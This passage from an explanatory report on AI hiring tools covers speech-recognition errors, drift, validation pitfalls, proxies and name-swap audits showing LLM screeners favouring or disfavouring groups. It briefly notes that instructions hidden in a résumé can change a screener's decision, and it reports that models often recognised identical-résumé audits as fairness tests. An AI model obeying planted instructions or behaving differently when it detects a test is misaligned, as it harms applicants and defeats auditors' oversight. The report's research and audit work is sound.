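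Engineers measure such errors with the word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for a job applicant, cites a 2024 study of several speech-recognition systems by Robin Zhao and colleagues. On average, the systems got half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and performed ten times worse for them than for hearing speakers. In a 200-word answer, that would mean about 100 errors, against perhaps 10 for a hearing speaker. The complaint also cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which popular commercial systems did significantly worse with Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers of English than with white speakers. It gives no error rate for the system used in the applicant's interview.

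The applicant, identified as D.K., is a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked in tax preparation at the software company Intuit since late 2019, had received a bonus every year and helped lead a team of about 400. In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied for promotion to Seasonal Manager. Intuit asked her to record a video interview on a platform made by HireVue.

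According to the ACLU's complaint, D.K. had already warned Intuit that the platform might exclude disabled applicants. She asked for captions typed by a person, and Intuit did not provide them. Parts of the interview had no subtitles. She did not get the job, and her feedback included advice to "practice active listening." The complaint also says that Intuit's software for checking whether staff followed their phone scripts had earlier misheard D.K. and marked her down for departing from the script. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

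The ACLU filed the complaint on 19 March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). It accuses Intuit and HireVue of disability and race discrimination. Their replies are known mainly from press reports, which the law firm Fisher Phillips summarises in *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. Intuit denies the allegations and says it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue says that Intuit did not use an AI-backed assessment for this job. If that is true, speech recognition cannot have lowered D.K.'s score, though the complaint about missing captions would stand. In its general guidance, HireVue describes accommodations as granted by the employer.

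No finding or settlement has become public. Bussing's *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* (2026) reports that the case was still with an administrative agency, where outsiders can see little of its progress, and predicts a settlement. A change of policy may also have affected the EEOC's part. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency dismissed another worker's charge under a September 2025 memorandum, but it's unclear whether the memorandum has affected D.K.'s charge.

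In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate another vendor, Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mostly about an emotional intelligence test, but the ACLU also argues that AI video interviews can work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.

### Drift

Drift is change in applicants, jobs or inputs that makes a trained tool less accurate over time. A recession may lead experienced people to apply for entry-level jobs, or a support job may move from telephone to chat. An LLM screener's scores can also change overnight if the vendor replaces the underlying model.

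Li and colleagues report that companies commonly train a tool once and keep using it. Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it takes time to help because a performance rating may arrive a year or more after the application. And if the tool has been rejecting a certain kind of applicant, the new data won't show whether such applicants have improved. In the 2020 version of their paper, Li, Raymond and Bergman simulated such changes and found that exploring tools learned about them more effectively.

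The largest current source of drift is probably applicants' use of LLMs to write their applications. A tailored cover letter used to take effort, which made it what economists, following Michael Spence's 1973 work, call a signal. It was informative because strong candidates found it easier or more worthwhile to write than weak ones did. That difference disappears when anyone can produce such a letter in seconds.

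Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants can do the job, and 60% of them write a tailored letter, compared with 20% of the others. Then 240 able applicants and 120 others send one, so 67% of the senders are able. If LLMs raise the share to 90% in both groups, 40% of the senders are able, the same as among all applicants. A tool trained on the old records will still give applicants higher scores for tailored letters. Retraining would remove this advantage, but the letters would still not help identify able applicants.

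Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for short coding jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. They used an LLM to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job post, and click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it. Bids ran from $30 to $250. Before LLMs, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised the chance of being hired by as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job.

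After LLMs came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the AI tool the site introduced in April 2023, better-tailored ones tended to take less effort.

To estimate the effect of losing written signals, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before LLMs and simulated it without them. In the simulation, freelancers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, those in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Employers had little else by which to judge ability, since visible characteristics such as a freelancer's reputation on the site accounted for only about 3% of its variation.

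These last figures are less secure than the before-and-after comparison because they depend on a model that estimates ability from freelancers' bids and effort, and on a simulation that removes the signal completely while holding everything else fixed. Employers filling permanent jobs can also interview people, so they may lose less. But tools that screen written applications are used before any interview, so the loss may be just as large for them.

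### Do LLM screeners prefer their own writing?

If employers use LLMs to judge applications that LLMs helped to write, the choice of model may matter. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several LLMs produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. They then had the models compare the versions. On a measure where 0 means no preference, the major models favoured their own versions over the human ones by 67% to 82%, after adjustment for content quality.

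In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. An audit that compares only race or sex groups could miss this gap.

It is less clear that the models prefer their own writing to that of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own versions over those of LLaMA 3.3-70B by 69% and over those of GPT-4o by 28%, but GPT-4o and LLaMA showed no consistent preference for their own. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for LLM-style prose. Style is also hard to separate completely from quality, because clearer writing makes a résumé better.

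Xu and colleagues tried two remedies: instructing the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and taking a majority vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognising their own text. These reduced the preference for a model's own text over human writing by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. All the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so an employer using a newer one would need to repeat the test. It can do so cheaply by submitting a résumé in both its original wording and an LLM's rewording, then comparing the results.

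## Whether the score predicts job performance

A vendor that describes its tool as validated may have any of four kinds of evidence in mind:

- Agreement with human raters. The tool's scores resemble those that people gave to the same applications or interviews.
- Reliability. Applicants who take the assessment twice get similar scores.
- Coverage of job content, or content validity. What the tool scores corresponds to what the job requires, as when an applicant to a call centre answers a simulated complaint.
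- Correlation with job performance, or criterion-related validity. People with higher scores turn out to do the job better.

An employer mainly wants to know about job performance, and the other three are at best indirect evidence of it. Reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with performance. If the reliability is 0.50, the correlation cannot exceed √0.50, or about 0.71, because half of the variance in the score is random error. But a reliable score can still be useless for predicting performance, as an applicant's shoe size would be. Content coverage helps an employer that hires too few people to calculate a correlation, provided the employer knows what the tool measures.

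Agreement with raters is the cheapest of the four to demonstrate, since nobody has to wait a year to see how the new hires work out. Suppose a tool's scores correlate at 0.66 with those of trained raters, and the raters' scores correlate at 0.20 with performance. If the tool's departures from the raters have nothing to do with performance, its own correlation with performance is 0.66 × 0.20 = 0.13. But the departures may be improvements or mistakes, and the two figures alone allow any value within

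0.66 × 0.20 ± √((1 − 0.66²)(1 − 0.20²)),

which runs from −0.60 to 0.87. No real tool is likely to come near either end. Still, a tool and its raters can agree closely because both reward fluent answers, in a job where fluency hardly matters.

### How a test can flatter a tool

A direct test against performance can also mislead. The crudest mistake is to test the tool on the people whose records trained it. In an ordinary regression fitted to n people, k predictors that are pure noise will on average account for k/(n − 1) of the variation in those people's performance. With 50 such predictors and 200 employees, a tool with no predictive value would on average account for about a quarter of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.50. Language tools often have hundreds or thousands of predictors.

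The remedy is to test the model on people whose records weren't used to train it. Tippins and colleagues list the usual ways to do this, such as setting aside a random 20% of the records or collecting new ones. When records are scarce, builders use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they split the records into ten parts, train a model on nine and use it to score the tenth. They repeat this for each part, so that every person has a score from a model that wasn't trained on that person's record. Then they compare the scores with the labels.

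A builder who tries many models and reports the one that did best on the test set will tend to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 worthless models are tested on the same 100 employees. Chance typically moves a correlation based on 100 people by about 0.10 in either direction, and if the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 correlations will average about 0.19. That is roughly the correlation reported for real tools. Models trained on the same records make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller than this. Campion and Campion (2023), in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, note that data scientists routinely keep the best performer, and that psychologists may see this as cherry-picking even when the builder has cross-validated. A builder can avoid the inflation by choosing the model on one set of people and reporting its accuracy on another set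 that played no part in the choice. Nested cross-validation makes the same separation within each fold.

Leakage occurs when a predictor contains information about the outcome that nobody would have at the time of the hiring decision. For example, a tool that predicts which employees will stay for a year might use the number of training courses on each person's file. People who left in their second month had taken few courses, so the number partly reveals who stayed. For a new applicant, it is always zero. Cross-validation won't reveal the problem, because the leak is present in every part of the data. The builder has to check when each piece of information entered the file.

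Cross-validation also mixes old records with new ones, so it can't show how drift affects the tool's accuracy. To test this, a builder can, for example, train the tool on people hired through 2023, score everyone who applied in 2024 using only their applications, and wait to see how those hired perform. The supervisors who rate them should not see the scores. This takes longer than any other test but comes closest to the way an employer will use the tool.

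A hiring tool's accuracy can be misleading even when the test behind it is sound. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants can do the job, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. A tool that advances 100 people, 40 of whom can do the job, is only 93% accurate, even though it finds most of the capable applicants and the first tool finds none.

| | Rejects everyone | Advances 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants advanced | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
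| Others advanced | 0 of 950 | 60 of 950 |
| Correct decisions | 950 | 930 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |

The useless tool has the higher accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that are correct. Precision and recall make the difference between the tools obvious. Precision is the share of advanced applicants who are able, and it is 40% for the second tool, compared with 5% able among all applicants. Recall is the share of able applicants whom the tool advances, which is 80% for the second tool and zero for the useless one. Employers can estimate precision from the people they hire, but they cannot calculate recall because of selective labels.

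### The favourable case

Campion reviewed nearly 20 studies, the first from 2016, and concluded that machine learning can meet the profession's standards. The tools' scores correlate with human ratings at around 0.60, about as highly as two people's ratings correlate with each other. Their correlation with job performance is about 0.20 before statistical corrections, close to that of mental ability tests, which employers have used for generations.

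A correlation of 0.20 is a small advantage in any single decision. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 56% of people with above-average scores will be above-average performers, compared with 44% of people with below-average scores. An employer filling hundreds of jobs may find that worthwhile, especially if the tool is cheap. In one early application that Campion cites, computer scoring saved $200,000 a year in assessors' time. There is better evidence that the tools do about as well as people at far lower cost than that they predict much better.

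Machine learning barely improved on ordinary regression at combining test scores in a large set of simulations by Landers and colleagues, except when there were few people for each predictor. Campion and Campion, who summarise the simulations in their review, see the main opportunity in scoring text and speech that employers used to ignore or pay people to assess.

### Managers' emails and recorded interviews

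One of the six projects in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) concerns an online assessment centre, a set of exercises that imitate a job. Candidates for front-line management responded by email to problems such as an irritated employee who kept arriving late. Human assessors scored the replies for coaching, influencing and customer focus. Three algorithms learned to reproduce the scores of 2,522 candidates and then scored another 630. The best, built on the language model BERT, matched the assessors at 0.69, and the other two, which relied on counting words and phrases, reached 0.65 and 0.62.

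The comparison with job performance used a separate group of 156 managers at four US companies, whose supervisors had rated them for research. It covered only two of the three skills.

| Correlation with supervisors' ratings | Human assessors | Average of the three algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Influencing | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The algorithms predicted performance slightly better than the assessors they had learned from. An algorithm can do this by learning what assessors generally reward without copying their lapses of attention. In another group, 164 people took the exercises twice, on average 27 months apart. The algorithms' two sets of scores correlated at 0.56 and the assessors' at 0.32, although different assessors scored the exercises each time.

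However, the sample had only 156 people, so the correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.40, which includes both of the assessors' figures. The managers already had their jobs, so they may have approached the exercises differently from applicants. It is also unclear what the algorithms detected. The BERT scores correlated at 0.74 with the length of the reply, compared with 0.50 for the assessors' scores. Koenig and colleagues argue that longer replies contain more of what the exercise calls for. That was probably true in 2010, when the performance data were new, but applicants can now use an LLM to write a long and thorough reply to any exercise.

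In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues built models to score recorded interviews on 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving. Four of the five researchers worked for HireVue, which sells such interviews. The team built the models from the answers of real applicants to many kinds of mostly entry-level jobs. Thirty people were hired and trained to rate the answers, with at least two raters for each. The models used only transcripts, not faces or tone of voice. Their scores correlated with the raters' at 0.66 on average. When applicants took a second interview about six weeks later, their two scores for the same competency correlated at 0.72.

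Liff and colleagues applied the finished models to five groups of workers or applicants whose data had not been used in training. The average uncorrected correlation with performance was 0.24. This is stronger evidence than a single small sample, and the models could not have fitted chance patterns in these groups. However, the measures of performance were rough. Call-centre agents, of whom there were 259, were judged by a customer survey that included a question about recommending the company, which depends on much besides the agent. Maintenance workers were rated by one supervisor on a three-point scale after three months. Rough measures usually make a correlation look too low, so they don't account for the positive result.

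There is less evidence that the 15 scores measure 15 different qualities. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, and communication scores correlated more strongly with the models' other scores (0.74) than with human ratings of communication. The separate scores a recruiter sees for composure and teamwork may largely reflect a single quality, perhaps skill at answering interview questions. *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* reports a similar overlap among four competencies that an LLM scored from the written answers of 117 people.

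Many of the people who produced this evidence worked for companies with an interest in it. Koenig's co-authors, for example, include staff of two assessment vendors and of Amazon. This is partly unavoidable, because vendors and large employers have the data, but it means that outsiders can check little of the evidence. Liff and colleagues offer other researchers anonymised predictors and performance figures but keep the interviews and transcripts private. For most products, outsiders have less to examine. Tippins and colleagues found in 2021 that the evidence behind vendors' claims of better prediction was often unavailable.

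### Personality scores

Some tools infer personality scores from an interview or a résumé. Campion found that these scores can correlate with the results of personality questionnaires, but that no study had yet shown that the scores predict job performance. The correlation is weak evidence that they do, since Campion reports that the questionnaires themselves have a poor record of predicting performance.

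Research on interviews is at an earlier stage than research on competencies. For *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues used mock interviews with 1,073 people in three samples. According to Liff and colleagues, models trained on interviewers' impressions of personality were twice as accurate as models trained on self-descriptions. When people repeated the interview about two weeks later, their scores correlated at only 0.50. The scores did predict college grades, which is some evidence that they measure something useful, but grades are very different from job performance.

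In *An External Stability Audit Framework* (2022), Alene Rhea and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial services that produced personality profiles from résumés and social media. They checked whether scores stayed the same when they changed things that should make no difference, so they did not need data on job performance. Crystal often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI kept linking résumés to other data, often wrongly. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was stable enough to count as a valid test. Both may have changed since 2022, but any employer could afford to repeat the method on the product it uses now.

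### Is machine learning incapable of bias?

In measurement, bias means error that systematically favours or harms a group, and a fixed formula can have a lot of it. Campion's statement that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias" is true of such a formula if bias instead means a personal dislike or a bad mood.

Campion adds in the review that a model will reflect any bias in its training data, which is right and contradicts the slogan. Campion also says that a model trained on unbiased data cannot be biased, which is too strong. A tool trained on perfectly fair ratings can still underrate deaf applicants if speech-recognition software garbles their answers, and it can predict performance poorly for a small group if nearly all its training records come from a large one.

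Campion also proposes that researchers presume past hiring data to be unbiased until someone proves otherwise, as a court presumes innocence. This is a poor rule for deciding whether to copy a pattern into thousands of future decisions, though it may be reasonable for deciding whom to punish, because label bias is hard to prove from the records it has distorted. Campion calls for research on how to tell biased data from unbiased data, and describes this as the most urgent question about group differences. The studies in the review mostly found that the tools did not widen differences in pass rates between groups, but this does not show whether the ratings the tools copied were fair.

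### What the tests of LLM screeners cover

The studies behind Campion's favourable case used models trained on human ratings or employees' records, so they are weak evidence for LLM screeners. Campion doubts that general-purpose LLMs will score applicants as well as purpose-built models do, and advises people without training not to use LLMs for scoring until there is more research.

Castleman and colleagues ran their paired-résumé test on nine LLMs from 2024 and 2025. Most models chose correctly more than 95% of the time when the candidates differed by three qualifications, but success rates ranged from 44% to 93% when they differed by only one, depending on the model and on which LLM had written the résumés. Such small differences are probably common among serious applicants for a competitive job. Most errors were ties, where the model declined to choose, and these do less harm than wrong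 choices if a person then looks at both candidates. On real résumés from an internet forum, the models' success rates fell by another nine percentage points on average.

The four newer models that Roy and colleagues tested had similar trouble. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. When asked to check qualifications one by one, the four models noticed a missing required qualification in 26% to 87% of cases. In the test for a software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time when asked for a yes-or-no decision.

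Scores from different models are not interchangeable. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off at which a model's scores best matched its own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer that switches models but keeps a pass mark of 60 could therefore unintentionally change who gets through. Instructions hidden in a résumé could also change a model's decision when the system did not clearly separate the applicant's text from the employer's rules.

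Passing these tests shows that a screener can match a résumé to a job advert. Neither Castleman's group nor Roy's measured job performance, so their results can't be compared with the 0.20 for trained tools.

### Where evidence is thinnest

The best evidence on performance covers tools that score written or spoken answers to set questions, using models trained on careful human ratings. There is also some evidence for tools that score job applications, such as the study of schoolteachers in Campion's review. Vendors widely sell products that match candidates to vacancies, but Campion found almost no independent research on how well they work. Campion's summary of the main findings does not cover games used to assess candidates.

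Campion also warns employers to evaluate a generic product themselves rather than assume it is accurate for their jobs. Few employers can do this properly, because to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, they need performance records for about 190 people who were scored before they were hired. A company that hires 30 people a year for a job would need more than six years to collect these records, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the tool.

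## Unequal treatment: when a protected characteristic changes the score

Unequal treatment, which US law calls disparate treatment, means scoring a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. A tool's scores can predict performance and still depend on characteristics the law forbids employers to consider. Unequal treatment is different from a gap in selection rates between groups, which can arise even when a tool applies the same rule to everyone.

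The clearest case is iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC's lawsuit alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age (EEOC, 2023). HR Dive reports that, according to the complaint, one woman applied with her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

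If nothing else changed, her age explains the rejection. The alleged rule also treated the sexes unequally, since it would reject a woman of 57 but not a man of the same age. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled for $365,000. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) describes the case as the EEOC's first AI discrimination lawsuit over hiring, but a programmer can write such a rule in one line, without machine learning.

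The settlement barred the company from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. That would stop a rule that uses dates of birth, but it would do much less against a tool that had learned from past decisions to prefer younger people, because the year of a degree indicates an applicant's age almost as well.

### Proxies

The year a candidate graduated is a proxy for age. Many useful predictors are proxies to some extent, so it matters why the tool uses them.

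Amazon's abandoned résumé tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Nearly all of those graduates are women, and there is no obvious reason why attending such a college would make someone a worse programmer, so this comes very close to marking people down for being women. Employment gaps are harder to judge. Women take more time out to raise children than men do, and illness and disability cause gaps too, but a long gap may also mean that someone's skills are out of date. A postcode can reveal race where neighbourhoods are segregated, but it also indicates commuting time, which may affect how long a person stays in the job. An employer concerned about this could use commuting time instead of the postcode.

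Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a job, and 150 of the women and 50 of the men have a gap in employment. If a tool deducts 10 points for a gap, the average score falls by 3 points for women and 1 point for men. But 350 women lose nothing, and 50 men lose 10 points each. If the employer chose this rule to keep women out, it would be treating them unequally. If it chose the rule because gaps do predict poor performance, the rule is the same for everyone and the complaint would be about unequal outcomes. A tool trained on biased labels falls between these cases, because nobody intended to exclude women but the deduction may exist only because past recruiters disliked hiring women.

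Computer scientists have tried to define the problem without referring to intentions. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes one such definition, counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and everything that group membership influences had changed accordingly. A woman who went to a women's college would have gone to a different college had she been a man, so a tool that penalises the college doesn't meet the definition. The definition is difficult to apply to employment gaps, since nobody knows what a particular woman's career would have looked like had she been a man.

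### Does removing the characteristic remove the discrimination?

Many employers delete names, sex and nationality from applications before anyone reads them, to prevent a tool from treating people differently because of this information. But the rest of the application may still reveal it.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether LLMs can infer an applicant's ethnic background from a résumé without a name. They used 20 invented résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a short passage about community activities and interests. All listed English as the only language. Nine fairly small LLMs classified each applicant as Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. On average, they identified the intended background 76% of the time. Accuracy was 100% with explicit cues and ranged from 9% to 69% across models with the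 faintest cues.

However, the models made almost no use of this information when scoring the résumés for a job. The average difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so their yes-or-no decisions could not have revealed a preference.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous résumés, stating that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. When the prompt described the company's culture, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, but suppressing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race caused much of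 it.

Withholding a protected characteristic from a tool can also make it less accurate. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose that men with a gap perform 10 points worse on average than men without one, but that a gap makes no difference among women, because most of the women were looking after children. A tool without data on sex will deduct 2.5 points from everybody with a gap, the average for the 150 women and 50 men who have one. A tool with that data would deduct nothing from the women and 10 points from the men. Its predictions would be more accurate for both groups, but it would be scoring people differently because of their sex.

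Deleting the characteristic therefore takes little effort and prevents the crudest unequal treatment, such as iTutorGroup's alleged rule. Someone has to test the tool to find out whether it still responds to group membership.

### The name-swap test

The usual test is a name swap. Researchers deliberately do what the iTutorGroup applicant did, submitting matched applications that differ only in a cue to group membership, usually the name. Economists developed the test to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the results of sending invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* recounts that employers called back candidates with distinctively White names 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

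Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap found by Kline and colleagues as 2.1 points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses 1.6, the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

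Because the applications are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in results must come from the name. The test can't detect discrimination through other proxies, since these are the same in both versions. If a man's name replaces a woman's, the résumé still lists the women's college, and a tool like Amazon's may give both versions the same low score. Many trained tools never receive the name, so they would pass automatically. The test is most useful for LLM screeners, which often read the whole application.

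### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs

Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan applied the method to 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. For each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone screen.

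If a model advances both candidates or rejects both, the pair provides no information about which name it prefers. Only pairs with different decisions do. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate advances, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the number of all pairs. Then

gap = (b − c) / n.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If race made no difference, b and c should be about equal, like heads and tails. McNemar's test measures how far they are from equal:

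χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The value is 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, which was released in March 2026.

A second test compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs per model. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names.

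| Model | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
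| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are weak enough that they could be due to chance in a set of 14 tests. Ten of the 12 later models tested for differences by sex favoured women. A preference for Black or female candidates is also unequal treatment, and Gao, Jiang and Yan do not regard the reversal as an improvement.

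The study suggests that the reversal came from changes in how companies train models to behave after the initial training on text. This is plausible but untested, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. The results also call for caution because GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test with the same prompt, so something besides the names must have differed between the two.

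How to interpret a gap also depends on the selection rate. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of all candidates, so having a White name made a candidate only about 2% more likely to advance, compared with 50% in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. But candidates with Black names were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on race or sex, yet it made different decisions in 1,775 of the race pairs (7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo). These differences didn't consistently favour either race. Some may be random, since LLMs can give different answers to the same request even on their most predictable setting. To separate random differences from those caused by the name, a tester has to submit the same application twice under the same name.

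### Name effects in résumé summaries

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, made that comparison for a different task. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of résumés under names suggesting eight combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the candidate suited the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The assessments were also similar on average but occasionally differed a lot. For one chief executive's job, Llama wrote of a candidate's "ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's.

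Two LLM judges then scored the candidates out of 10. The table gives the chance that two of the eight names would fall on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6 when Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. With the fourth sentence alone, these differences largely disappeared, but individual decisions became less stable, which an audit that compares only group averages would miss.

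In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large change in wording, so did rerunning the model with the same name, so the name was often not the underlying cause. Nghiem and colleagues therefore suggest running each application twice and sending those with unstable results to a person. This requires no information about applicants' race or sex. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may be more stable.

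### Why the studies disagree

Some studies report that LLMs favour White men, others that they favour Black women, and others find no preference. Most of these results are compatible, because the studies tested different models on different tasks.

The most widely quoted result in the first group comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. The simulated screener selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. These percentages measure how often a preference was detectable, not how large it was.

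The result for race depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, roughly matching the groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The first test is closer to what real applicants would experience, but the second better separates the effect of race from that of how common a name is. The study is poor evidence about current screeners because all three models were built on Mistral-7B, which dates from 2023, and were used only to measure similarity, whereas an LLM screener answers questions about candidates.

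The direction of the bias can change with the task, even within one model. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 three separate questions about 120 résumés. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and generally rated women as better qualified, but most offered women less pay.

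Keita and colleagues also found lower salary estimates for women. They made a male and a female version of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. They tested each model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates for male versions were higher, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

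However, the male and female versions differed in their pronouns and descriptions as well as their names, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues swapped the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions. When DeepSeek acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised its salary estimate by 1.47% and the male-coded descriptions raised it by 1.03%, which together account for the full 2.50% gap. The descriptions had an effect in all eight combinations tested, but the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only four. The word choices in a real résumé could therefore affect an estimated salary even if the employer removed the name. These were older models too, and OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5.

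*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested the newest models of any of these studies: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already released newer ones. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 résumés and 40 names for hiring, and ran similar tests for lending and medical triage. The models rated candidates, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black candidates' chance of making the shortlist was 0.2 points lower than White candidates', a difference within the margin of error.

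The design of a test can create a gap between groups or hide one. When the models ranked candidates of varying quality, being listed first had about twice the effect of the largest group difference, though that comparison is uncertain. When four résumés were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equally, and 89% of the time they afterwards described the request as a fairness or bias test. They did the same when the résumés differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove a hidden racial preference.

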